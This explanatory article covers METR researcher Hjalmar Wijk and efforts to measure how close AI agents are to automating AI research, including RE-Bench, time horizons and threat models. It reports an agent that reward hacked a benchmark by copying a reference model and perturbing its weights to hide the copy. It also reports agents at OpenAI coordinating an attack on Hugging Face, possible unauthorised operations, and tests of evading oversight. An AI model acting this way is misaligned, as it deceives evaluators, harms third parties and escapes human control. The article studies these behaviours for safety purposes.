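# Hjalmar Wijk on measuring how close AI agents are to automating AI research

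## Who is Hjalmar Wijk, and what does METR measure?

Hjalmar Wijk is a researcher at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, pronounced "meter"), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what the most advanced AI systems can do on their own. Much of his work there relates to how close AI systems are to taking over the job of AI researchers. He was lead author of RE-Bench, a 2024 experiment in which AI systems and human experts worked on the same machine-learning problems. In 2026 he took part in two investigations of how AI systems behave inside the companies that build them.

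Wijk studies AI agents. A language model alone turns one piece of text into another. An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so that it can carry out tasks with many steps. The model writes a command, the program executes it and returns the output, and the model reads the output and writes the next command. This repeats until the agent finishes or runs out of time.

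AI R&D automation means AI systems doing some or all of the work of developing better AI. It ranges from an assistant that completes a line of training code for an engineer to an agent that would do nearly all of the work by choosing the experiments, running them and training its own successor. Most disagreements about how far automation has come are about the cases between these two.

### From Oxford to threat modelling

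Wijk worked on the more theoretical side of AI safety before he turned to measurement. According to METR's biography, *Hjalmar Wijk*, he holds an MSc from Oxford and began a doctorate in computer science there, then withdrew to join METR. Before that he worked on AI risk and strategy at the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford, and at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how advanced technology could lead to suffering on a vast scale.

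Before he spent years measuring AI agents, Wijk wrote an essay on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish. In it he tried to restate the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend, without relying on words like "agency", "goals" or "optimization".

His biography now lists him as Chief Scientist, with threat modelling as his field. A threat model is a specific account of how an AI system could come to cause serious harm, and METR uses threat models to decide what to test. It then runs capability evaluations, sets of scored tasks that show what a system can do, but not whether it would be inclined to do it.

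METR's first major threat model concerned autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), an AI system's ability to keep itself running, obtain resources and adjust to obstacles without human help. "An AI escapes and spreads" is too vague to test, but the AI would have to copy itself to other servers and get more computing power, and researchers can turn each of those steps into a task. If agents keep failing at a step the scenario requires, that is evidence against the scenario for now. The evidence is weaker if researchers put little effort into helping the agent succeed, since a badly built agent may fail at something a better one could do.

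It is harder to say how much of this ability would be dangerous. In one post, Wijk proposed a concrete danger threshold for ARA, which he labelled rough. He has also said that he expects many of his METR colleagues to disagree with his later views on threat models, so his views are not necessarily the organisation's.

### ARC Evals and the trial run of 2023

METR began in the autumn of 2022 as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by the researcher Paul Christiano. Within months it was testing two of the leading models of the day, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, before their release.

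Beth Barnes, who led the project, described the work in March 2023. Her team wanted to know whether the models could autonomously gain resources and evade human oversight. They tried to draw out these abilities in a controlled setting, with researchers supervising anything that might be dangerous. As the team had expected, the models could not plan and carry out the dangerous activities by themselves, but they managed several of the components. Given only the ability to write and run code, they had some success, though not reliably, at simple web browsing, getting people to do things for them and making long-term plans. Barnes called the testing insufficient "for many reasons" and hoped it would become more rigorous as the models became more capable.

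When LessWrong readers pressed ARC Evals on how thin its GPT-4 evaluation looked, Wijk replied that it had been "sort of a trial run". He explained in his answers, which LessWrong collects in *All of Hjalmar_Wijk's Comments + Replies*, that collaborations with the AI companies were at an early stage. The main lesson he drew was that somebody urgently needed to work out how to evaluate dangerous capabilities at all. He did not consider the evaluation nearly good enough for future models that carried more risk, and he asked readers to hold both ARC and the companies to a much higher standard from then on.

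One reader, Jurgen Gravestein, answered that this sounded like "an experiment waiting for it all to go wrong". OpenAI had just released a very capable model, and the outside testers were saying that people should expect more of outside testers. His complaint is stronger as a criticism of the process than of GPT-4, because a crude test can be good enough for a model that is far from being dangerous. That justification weakens as models improve, as Wijk effectively admitted in his remark about future models.

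ARC Evals had not tested very early versions of GPT-4 because the organization did not exist yet. In the same period, Wijk also wrote that it would be valuable in future to evaluate models during training, or to scale them up in small steps and test at each one. Once a model is trained, its developer can use it internally long before releasing it to the public. METR later made this an official position, arguing in a January 2025 article listed in its *Updates* that testing before public release is an inadequate framework for managing AI risk.

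According to the same list, ARC Evals announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and it became METR that December.

The fuller technical account of the early tests, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), came out the same month. Wijk is the ninth of its thirteen authors. The team built four simple agents on top of GPT-4 and Claude and gave them twelve tasks relevant to ARA. The agents completed only the easiest tasks and made some progress on harder ones. The team could not rule out from these tests that agents in the near future would manage ARA, and they did not think the results offered much assurance about the next generation of models.

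The result is long out of date as a description of AI agents. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents now complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, when progress is easy to verify.

Some time after the change of name, Wijk argued on LessWrong against a claim that existing systems already counted as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. His first example of what he thought models still lacked was the ability to earn a living, which most people manage by finding paid work and doing it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that all of Wijk's examples came down to a lack of skill at acting as an agent. Wijk agreed that this was an important part of the gap. He added that it might not be very hard to close, and that closing it could lead to rapid further improvement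 as AI systems helped to build better ones.

### Why safety policies began to name AI research

That last possibility is why AI R&D automation became something to test for. It entered company policy through a mechanism METR helped design.

In September 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, set out the basic components of what it called a responsible scaling policy. A company that adopts one commits in advance that, if tests show a model has reached a certain level of capability, it will have certain protections in place before going further. The first companies published such policies that month. Sixteen companies agreed to write them at the AI Seoul Summit, an intergovernmental meeting in May 2024, and by March 2025 twelve companies had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

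Wijk has said that a real policy of this kind, as opposed to a general promise to be careful, should constrain the creation and containment of a model as well as its release, and should spell out red lines. A commenter replied that no existing policy met this standard, since each let the company's own leadership decide when its protections were sufficient. In a similar exchange, Wijk read Anthropic's policy as a fairly strong commitment to put security measures in place before building models that passed its tests for autonomy or potential for misuse. Zach Stein-Perlman noticed that the security section used the phrase "labs should" rather than "we will", as a commitment would. The dispute matters for the measurements too, because test results protect people only if they trigger some action.

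Replication was the first capability that outside testers got AI companies to agree to test for. METR takes credit for this in a job advertisement, citing the companies' pledge to test for replication in their voluntary commitments to the White House. METR may be overstating its role, as organisations tend to in job advertisements, but ARC Evals was certainly early. METR turned next to AI research. In May 2024 it began hiring machine-learning engineers for a project to evaluate AI R&D capabilities, and it released RE-Bench that November.

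In its recruiting post for the project, METR said its main reason was that the risk from a system that can substantially improve itself is hard to put a limit on. Ordinary capability testing relies on a margin of safety. A company finds that a model is well short of some dangerous level of capability and assumes it will stay short until the next test, because people have a rough idea how fast models improve. That idea comes from years in which humans did the research. If AI systems take over the research, the pace can change, and the margin may vanish between tests. METR worried that new dangerous capabilities could then appear far faster than anyone could build protections against them.

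AI research is an unusual entry on a list of dangerous capabilities. Nobody is hurt when an agent writes a good training script, and companies want agents that can do it. If an agent could help build a weapon, by contrast, its developer could simply try to train that ability away. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) says that companies with capable agents may have strong reasons to use them to automate their own work. It also says that researchers, governments and leading AI companies have all acknowledged the risk of automating AI research, and that developers' safety policies name it.

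By late 2025 METR had combined its work on AI R&D automation and its older work on autonomous capabilities into a single programme, according to its *Progress Report* (2025). That makes sense because an agent that can run a long research project unattended has most of what it would need to run other long projects unattended. In May and November 2026, METR also reviewed what Anthropic had written about automated R&D in its risk reports.

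### From testing models to inspecting companies

METR now describes its purpose as finding out whether the developers of the most advanced agents are on track to lose control of them. For most of its history it has measured how well agents do computer-based work, which ranges from minor changes to a program up to AI research without human help. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an agent can complete with a given probability. More recently METR has also studied whether agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone would catch them. According to a footnote on its website, METR used to list finding new cybersecurity exploits among the things AI systems would probably be able to do someday, but removed it because they can do it now.

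Wijk's work has moved in the same direction. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that publishes careers advice and interviews, says in *Landmark new METR report* (2026) that he and his colleague Ajeya Cotra led METR's largest assessment so far. That assessment, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), concluded that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations, but could not have made them highly robust. In August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which reports on six days they spent at OpenAI studying how its agents came to coordinate a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

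This work depends on AI companies' cooperation. METR takes no funding from them and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses their models, often for free. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR let each company redact or anonymise what it had shared, and withdraw without public notice at any point before approving the release of its information. METR also says it held back some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions. It disclosed all of this itself, which counts in its favour, but its reported findings still deserve more weight than its silence about any particular company.

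The investigators in the OpenAI inquiry had six days to get through more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents, along with 1,300 transcripts, far more than three people could read. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, they relied heavily on AI agents to do the reading, including one that had taken part in the attack. Cotra told Axios that the investigators did not believe this agent had deceived them, but that they had no way to confirm this.

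## How did RE-Bench compare AI agents with human experts, and what did it find?

RE-Bench, short for Research Engineering Benchmark, gives AI agents and human experts the same machine-learning problems on the same hardware and compares how far they get in the same amount of time. Few tests of automated AI research existed when METR built it. Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2025) write in *RE-Bench* that none of them was both highly realistic and designed to allow a direct comparison with people.

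Wijk and colleagues aimed to measure how well AI systems do specific parts of AI research. They chose parts of research engineering, the practical side of machine-learning research, which includes writing training code, running experiments and making programs faster.

The paper appeared in July 2025 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, but its scores date from late 2024, and newer models have far surpassed them. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a table built from METR's run logs, Claude Opus 4.6 has a success rate of 97%, compared with 9% for the newer of the two Claude 3.5 Sonnet models in the original experiment.

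### The seven environments

Each RE-Bench problem is an environment with instructions, starting code, computing hardware and a scoring program. The participant tries to improve on the starting code and can generally run the scoring program along the way to score the current version.

The table follows the descriptions of the seven environments in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). Fine-tuning means training an existing model further. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. GPUs are the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI.

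| Environment | The task | What the score depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Make a fine-tuning script run faster without changing its behaviour | Time to fine-tune a model on 1,000 examples |
| Optimize a Kernel | Write a low-level GPU program that computes the running total of a function | Time to process 100 billion random inputs |
| Fix Embedding | Repair a language model with a scrambled word table | Loss of the repaired model |
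| Scaling Law Experiment | Use small training runs to predict the best settings for a much larger one | Loss at the chosen settings, plus the error in the predicted loss |
| Restricted Architecture MLM | Build a text-prediction model without using division or exponentiation | Loss of the model |
| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Turn GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, into a good chatbot | How often another model prefers its answers to those of two other versions of GPT-2 |
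| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | Get GPT-3.5 to solve programming-contest problems in the language Rust | Share of 175 unseen problems solved |

Some of the environments resemble everyday work at an AI company. Companies can't find the right settings by repeating their largest training runs, so they experiment on small models and extrapolate. In the scaling environment, the large run takes 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, and each experiment must use less than a fiftieth of that.

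Other tasks are deliberately strange. In one, participants must build a language model without using division. Nobody at an AI company has to do this, but standard designs rely on division, so a participant who has memorised a tutorial gets stuck and has to invent something. Beth Barnes of METR says in *METR Updates & Research Directions* that her team often adds such twists to stop models from reciting a known solution. In Fix Embedding, another puzzle, the entries in a model's word table are shuffled, so the entry for "dog" may sit where another word's should be. Participants know only that the table is corrupt, and get a smaller, intact model to work with.

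Neev Parikh, a co-author of the paper, described the other design goals in The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a podcast interview recorded in December 2024. The team wanted some progress to be easy, because they would learn very little from a test on which everybody scores zero. They also wanted enough room for improvement that nobody would run out of things to do within eight hours. METR also had to be able to afford the hardware. The Rust environment needs no GPU, several others need one, two or four, and none needs more than six.

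### How the scoring works

Seconds, loss and percentages of solved problems cannot go into one average as they stand. METR therefore converts each result into a normalised score, on which 0 is the starting solution and 1 is a strong reference solution:

normalised score = (result − starting result) ÷ (reference result − starting result)

The person who designs an environment also writes its reference solution. They are usually a specialist in the area and have several days or a week to work on it. The reference solution is hard to match in eight hours, but participants can beat it and score above 1.

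For the two speed environments, the "result" in the formula is the logarithm of the running time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the starting script takes 400 seconds and the reference version takes 100. Cutting the time to 200 seconds scores log(400/200) ÷ log(400/100), which is 0.5. Halving it again to 100 seconds adds another 0.5, and so does halving it to 50 seconds, for a total of 1.5. If the formula used plain seconds, the first halving would add 0.67 and the third only 0.17, although the third is probably the hardest.

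Fix Embedding and the restricted model task similarly use log(loss − 1.5) as the result. A drop in loss from 3.5 to 2.5 counts as much as a drop from 2.5 to 2.0, because each halves the distance to 1.5.

### The experts and the agents

METR recruited 61 experts. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) lists three sources: its staff's professional networks, applicants for its research and engineering jobs, and graduate students. METR matched people to environments by background, so that someone with a lot of fine-tuning experience would get a fine-tuning problem. Most made one attempt and a few made more, for a total of 71, or about ten per environment.

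Each attempt lasted eight hours. METR asked the experts to reach a good score within the first two hours and then the best score they could by the end. It later acknowledged that this may have lowered their scores at both points, since they had to balance quick gains against slower strategies that might score higher. The experts could also browse the web and use AI assistants. Kwa and colleagues note that this may have raised the human scores, but by late 2024 engineers without AI assistants would have been an odd baseline.

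The experiment compared these people with several publicly available models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR ran the models in two scaffolds, the programs that turn a model into an agent. Modular, METR's own scaffold, is a simple loop in which the model can freely run commands and look at files.

The other program, AIDE, comes from the company Weco AI and gives the model much less freedom. Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) describe it in *AIDE* as a search through a tree of complete programs. AIDE first prompts the model for several different drafts and runs each one. If a draft crashes, AIDE gives the model the error message and a limited number of attempts to fix it. Once it has working drafts, AIDE usually takes the highest-scoring one and requests a single change, so that any effect on the score must come from that change. The new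 version joins the tree and the cycle repeats. AIDE keeps the prompt short by summarizing earlier attempts. At the end, it returns the best program in the tree.

o1-preview did much better in AIDE than in Modular, while the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet did somewhat better in Modular. Parikh suspected that o1-preview was better at answering questions than at acting as an agent, which would suit AIDE because the model only has to edit one Python file. His explanation was tentative, since results from a third program might not have fit the pattern.

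### Time budgets and best-of-k

METR compared people and agents at equal time budgets, meaning the total working time allowed on an environment. Parikh said that the team started with time because it was simpler. Labour is expensive for humans and cheap for agents, so a fair comparison by cost would have meant varying the spending on labour and on computing separately, which is hard when every human data point takes an expert a full day.

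A participant can split a time budget into several attempts, each from a clean start, and keep only the best result. Eight hours, for example, is enough for four two-hour attempts or sixteen half-hour attempts. This is called best-of-k, where k is the number of attempts.

Best-of-k helps most when an agent's scores vary widely between attempts. For example, an agent with a 75% chance of scoring 0 and a 25% chance of scoring 0.8 averages 0.2 per attempt. The chance that four attempts all score 0 is 0.75⁴, or about 32%, so the best of four is 0.8 about 68% of the time and averages 0.55. With sixteen attempts, the average best score rises to 0.79. An agent that scores 0.2 every time has the same average per attempt but gains nothing from extra attempts.

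The real agents were closer to the first kind. They did much better with many short attempts than with one eight-hour run. The newer Claude did best with half-hour attempts and o1-preview with two-hour ones.

No human worked longer than eight hours on an attempt, so METR constructed the scores for longer human budgets the same way. For 16 hours, it drew two experts' attempts at the same environment, kept the higher score, and averaged the results over many draws. If three experts had scored 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, their average would be 0.6, but the average of the higher score in each of the three possible pairs would be 0.87. The 32-hour figure uses the best of four attempts.

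The best-of-four human score is an imperfect estimate of what one engineer could do in four days. Each attempt starts from nothing, while one engineer would remember the work from earlier days, which makes the human figure too low. But taking the best of four also favors the most talented person, while an agent's attempts all come from the same model and differ only by luck, which makes the human figure too high. It is not obvious which effect is larger, and METR has acknowledged that its human figures beyond eight hours might not show how well people would do with more time.

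Best-of-k requires that the participant can tell which attempt was best and that a failed attempt does no lasting damage. RE-Bench mostly meets both requirements, because it has a scoring program and METR can wipe an environment and start again. Parikh pointed out that many real tasks allow only one try or have no score to check. Even within RE-Bench, best-of-k can reward luck. In the scaling environment, models often did well by happening to pick good numbers, and METR left that environment out when it tested DeepSeek-V3 a few months later.

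### Who scored higher

The experts usually made progress. Wijk and colleagues report that 82% of the experts' attempts (about 58 of the 71) scored above zero, and 24% (about 17) matched or beat the reference solution. The experts' average score after eight hours was 0.64, according to METR. So the problems were hard, but people could solve them in the time allowed. If people couldn't, an agent's failure would be difficult to interpret.

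Whether the agents or the human experts scored higher depended on the time budget. With two hours per environment, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 total hours across several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

The fourfold lead is less impressive than it sounds, because the experts had achieved so little by then. They spent much of the first two hours reading the code, looking up methods and working out what the problem was. Agents skip that stage and can make progress within 15 minutes. In Parikh's words, they "just vomit out some code and run it and test it". The agents had internet access, but METR did not see them look up documentation. The experts' reading helped them later, when they knew the problem well enough to make larger improvements while the agents were still trying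 variations on their first idea.

Jiang and colleagues report that o1-preview in AIDE led the human experts for up to six hours, after which the humans caught up. They attribute this to AIDE's simple strategy, which mostly improves the current best program and can get stuck when no single change makes that program better. Jiang and several co-authors work for Weco AI, which developed AIDE, so this explanation is not self-serving. They also call AIDE's results comparable with those of top AI scientists, which is too generous. Parikh said METR had not been able to recruit the very best people, and that he would expect the agents to rank lower if it had. Even against the experts METR did recruit, the agents ranked between the 10th and 40th percentile at eight hours.

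The agents improved fairly predictably with more time. With 64 hours in total, the best of them averaged a score of about 0.6, almost what people reached in eight hours. That took eight times as much computing time, because the total includes the failed attempts as well as the successful one.

These results probably understate what the 2024 models could do, because METR had put only limited effort into the agent programs. Parikh said it was inefficient for agents to start each new attempt without anything they had learned in earlier ones. He said he would not be that surprised if agents matched the experts at eight hours by the end of 2025, possibly with the models that already existed.

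### The record kernel and the cost of an agent

In one environment, an agent using o1-preview in AIDE wrote a faster kernel than any of the nine experts who had tried the problem. A kernel is a small program written to run as fast as possible on a GPU. Like the best human solutions and the reference solution, the agent's kernel used Triton, a language for GPU programming. It was still some way from the theoretical limit. A METR researcher later produced a faster kernel by combining ideas from the human solutions and the agent's.

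Kernel writing suits an agent like AIDE well. The program has to return the right numbers, and timing it gives an exact score after every change, so the agent can try many versions and reliably identify the best. Even so, a model that struggled to work for hours on end outperformed specialists at their own job, the kind of striking result that a ranking based on average scores hides.

An average eight-hour agent run cost $123. That was about a fifteenth of what METR paid a human for the same period, according to figures in The Cognitive Revolution's interview. Each run used an average of 29 million input tokens and half a million output tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word).

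This comparison leaves out the GPUs, which cost the same whoever uses them. The host, Nathan Labenz, suggested a price of about $2 an hour for Nvidia's H100, a GPU widely used in AI. At that price, using six of them for eight hours adds $96 to the cost of both the human and the agent, so the human becomes roughly nine times as expensive instead of fifteen. In research that needs thousands of GPUs, the saving on labour would barely reduce the total cost. Repeated attempts would also be much less attractive, because each one would add to the GPU bill.

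### Where the agents failed

The agents' main weakness was that they settled on an approach in the first few minutes and kept returning to it after it had stopped working. Some ran out of GPU memory, tried again and ran out again. Others made an unfounded assumption and built on it without ever checking it, so their work got steadily worse. Fresh starts helped so much because wiping the environment was the only reliable way to get rid of a bad idea.

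Parikh thought the agents' real problem was planning far enough ahead and carrying out a long series of steps that fit together, rather than the limit on how much text a model can take in at once. METR's agent program shortened long messages and saved the full output to a file that the agent could open, but Parikh could not recall ever seeing an agent open one.

The results from environments where agents did badly support his view. Jiang and colleagues report that AIDE struggled with larger codebases and with improvements that took several steps. In the Rust environment, it tended to repeat small local fixes when it needed a new strategy. The agents also left much of their hardware idle, whereas an engineer with several GPUs would normally run experiments in parallel.

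In Optimize LLM Foundry, the participant has to speed up a fine-tuning script, and tests check that the resulting model stays close to a reference model. One agent reasoned that it could skip the training and copy the reference model, which would take almost no time and pass the tests. It also proposed making small random changes to some of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to simulate training.

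This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task as intended. Nobody had prompted the agent to look for loopholes. Labenz thought the random changes looked like an attempt to hide what the agent had done. Parikh agreed that the changes would make the copy look like a trained model to anyone who checked. He called the agent's behavior cheating, but he also thought it might have misunderstood the purpose of the task, as an intern might.

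## How well have the RE-Bench results held up?

The best agents now pass nearly every RE-Bench problem, but this is limited evidence that they could automate AI research, because the benchmark covers only a narrow part of it. Its seven problems have clear goals and quick feedback, and none involves working with colleagues or a large codebase. Researchers at AI companies may spend weeks deciding what to try and wait even longer to learn whether it worked.

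### What the test leaves out

METR concedes most of this. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which covers RE-Bench and METR's other tasks, describes the tasks as much "cleaner" than real work. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result. METR compares the people who attempt them to new hires or freelancers, because they know nothing about the project beforehand. An experienced employee would do equivalent work faster. METR also found that agents do substantially worse when someone judges their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

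In a note on the limits of its measurements, METR (2026) acknowledges that most human projects that last months require collaboration. None of METR's tasks require it, and none involve a back-and-forth with a human. So METR's results can't show whether an agent could replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, let alone one who works without any.

Outside researchers Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) make a different criticism in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, arguing that current benchmarks mainly test software engineering and neglect other parts of research, such as coming up with ideas and deciding which to pursue. They also doubt that benchmark scores directly measure productivity gains, since an agent that does well alone may be hard to fit into a company's work. They recommend that companies also track how researchers spend their time and how much of the research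 budget goes to computing instead of people.

### How cheating distorts a score

Reward hacking can make an agent look much better than it is. In the fine-tuning environment, one agent considered copying the reference model instead of training its own. In a made-up example, the starting script takes 400 seconds, the reference version takes 100, and the copying trick takes 4. The trick's normalised score is log(400/4) ÷ log(400/100), or about 3.3, compared with 1 for the reference version.

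If the same agent also makes four honest attempts that score 0.2 each, its average over all five, including the 3.3 it got by cheating, is 0.82. That is higher than the 0.64 the human experts averaged across the benchmark, although the agent is much worse at the task. Best-of-k makes the problem worse because it keeps only the highest score, which here comes from cheating. With only seven environments, a score of 3.3 on one adds almost 0.5 to the overall average.

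Pass-or-fail scoring limits how much a cheating run can distort the results, because the run counts as only one pass however extreme its score, but that pass is still false. To catch reward hacking, METR flags suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and manual inspection, and several people then review them and correct the scores. In October 2025 METR also published MALT, a dataset of agent behaviours that threaten the integrity of evaluations. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, has used MALT to test how reliably different monitoring systems detect such behaviour.

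### How later models scored

The pass rates below come from Stanford AIMS Lab's table of METR's run logs.

| Model | RE-Bench pass rate |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (newer version) | 9% |
| o3 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 38% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

These pass rates can't be compared with the normalised scores from the original experiment. If the pass mark were 1, an agent that scored 0.95 on every attempt would never pass, while one that alternated between 0 and 1.1 would pass half the time, despite a much lower average. The 97% for Opus 4.6 therefore doesn't mean that it scored 0.97 or beat the human experts by any particular margin.

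The pass rates are also imprecise. METR normally runs each task six times, which gives 42 runs over seven environments, so a single run can change the result by more than two percentage points. Among OpenAI models, the pass rate fell from 38% for GPT-5 to 25% for GPT-5.3-Codex, although the later models were meant to be better at this kind of work. Differences in the agent programs or in how many runs METR marked down for cheating might explain some of the drop. Still, the jump from 9% to 97% is far too large to be noise, and it puts RE-Bench close to saturation.

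### Measuring ability in hours of human work

A pass rate depends heavily on which tasks are in the test. METR's time horizon instead expresses an agent's ability as a length of human working time, which lets METR add harder tasks without starting a new scale. METR's blog post *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that task length is a sensible measure of difficulty because agents seem to struggle more with long sequences of actions than with individual steps.

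METR first pays skilled people to attempt each task. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs 4 hours and another needs 16, the task counts as 8 hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks. It then runs the agent on every task and fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The curve can be written as:

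chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the agent's time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent's chance of success is 50%.

An agent with a time horizon of 2 hours and a β of 1 has a predicted success rate of 80% on half-hour tasks, 67% on one-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks, so its horizon at 80% reliability is only half an hour. GPT-5 was close to this. The LessWrong user tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that METR put its horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%.

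A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can also be far from 50%. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

RE-Bench supplies some of the longer tasks in METR's suite. The rest of the suite comes from HCAST, METR's larger collection of software tasks, and from a set of short problems. Wijk co-authored the paper that introduced the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (first version, 2025), but was not its lead author.

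Two reanalyses suggest that the growth in time horizons is more trustworthy than their exact values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could also change the doubling time.

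In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) questioned the shape of the curve. In data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that took people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that took 2 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

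### Why measurement is getting harder

METR estimates the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. This requires tasks that the agent fails as well as tasks it completes, and METR is running short of tasks that agents fail. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Few tasks in the suite are that long, and METR has more often had to guess how long they take people. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein warning that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

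Despite that uncertainty, by early March 2026 Cotra considered her forecasts much too conservative. In January she had predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with its current tasks.

METR started building longer tasks in 2025, but these are slow to calibrate, because timing one expert on a month-long task takes a month. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on November 20, 2026. The second half of the title, "are getting harder to measure", is as important as the first. Wijk is not among the eleven contributors.

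The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that required judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

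METR's staff may have high standards for evaluations, since designing them is their job. But the result fits how companies train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best when a program can check the answer. Programs can check code and mathematics, but it may take months to learn whether a new research direction is good. Training therefore improves the most easily tested skills fastest, so a benchmark with automatic scoring will tend to make agents look better at research than they are.

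### The AI 2027 forecast

One of the best-known forecasts of AI progress also used RE-Bench. It accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, and predicted when AI would outperform the best human coders. One of the forecast's methods estimated when agents would saturate RE-Bench, then added time for the remaining gaps, such as working in large codebases and without quick feedback. This was a reasonable way to use the benchmark, because it didn't assume that agents would outperform the best human coders as soon as they saturated RE-Bench.

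Agents reached or nearly reached that milestone by February 2026, if Opus 4.6's pass rate is a fair guide. The rest of the forecast is harder to judge, but in August 2025 it seemed too fast. Commenters on tdo's post pointed out that GPT-5's horizon at 80% success was 25 minutes, while the scenario's curve reached four hours by the end of the year. Scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, were about 75%, while the scenario called for 85% by the end of that month.

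By November 2026, the blogger Mowshowitz thought events were several months ahead of the scenario (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). He based this on METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, which is a different quantity from the time horizon.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario were too long by a factor of more than 100 for both companies. Naam compares extrapolations with messy everyday work, so these figures don't refute METR's measurements on its own tasks. But they are a strong reason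 not to treat a horizon on tidy coding tasks as a horizon for research. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across types of valuable work.

Forecasts of this kind also depend on an assumption, which nobody can yet check, about how time horizons would come to grow faster than exponentially. There is a good argument that they must at some point, because an AI as capable as people at everything would have an infinite time horizon. METR notes that the forecasters' model is highly sensitive to how this happens, and that there is little data on it.

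### Measuring the speed-up at Anthropic

METR has also tried to measure the effect of AI on research inside a company. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

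The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

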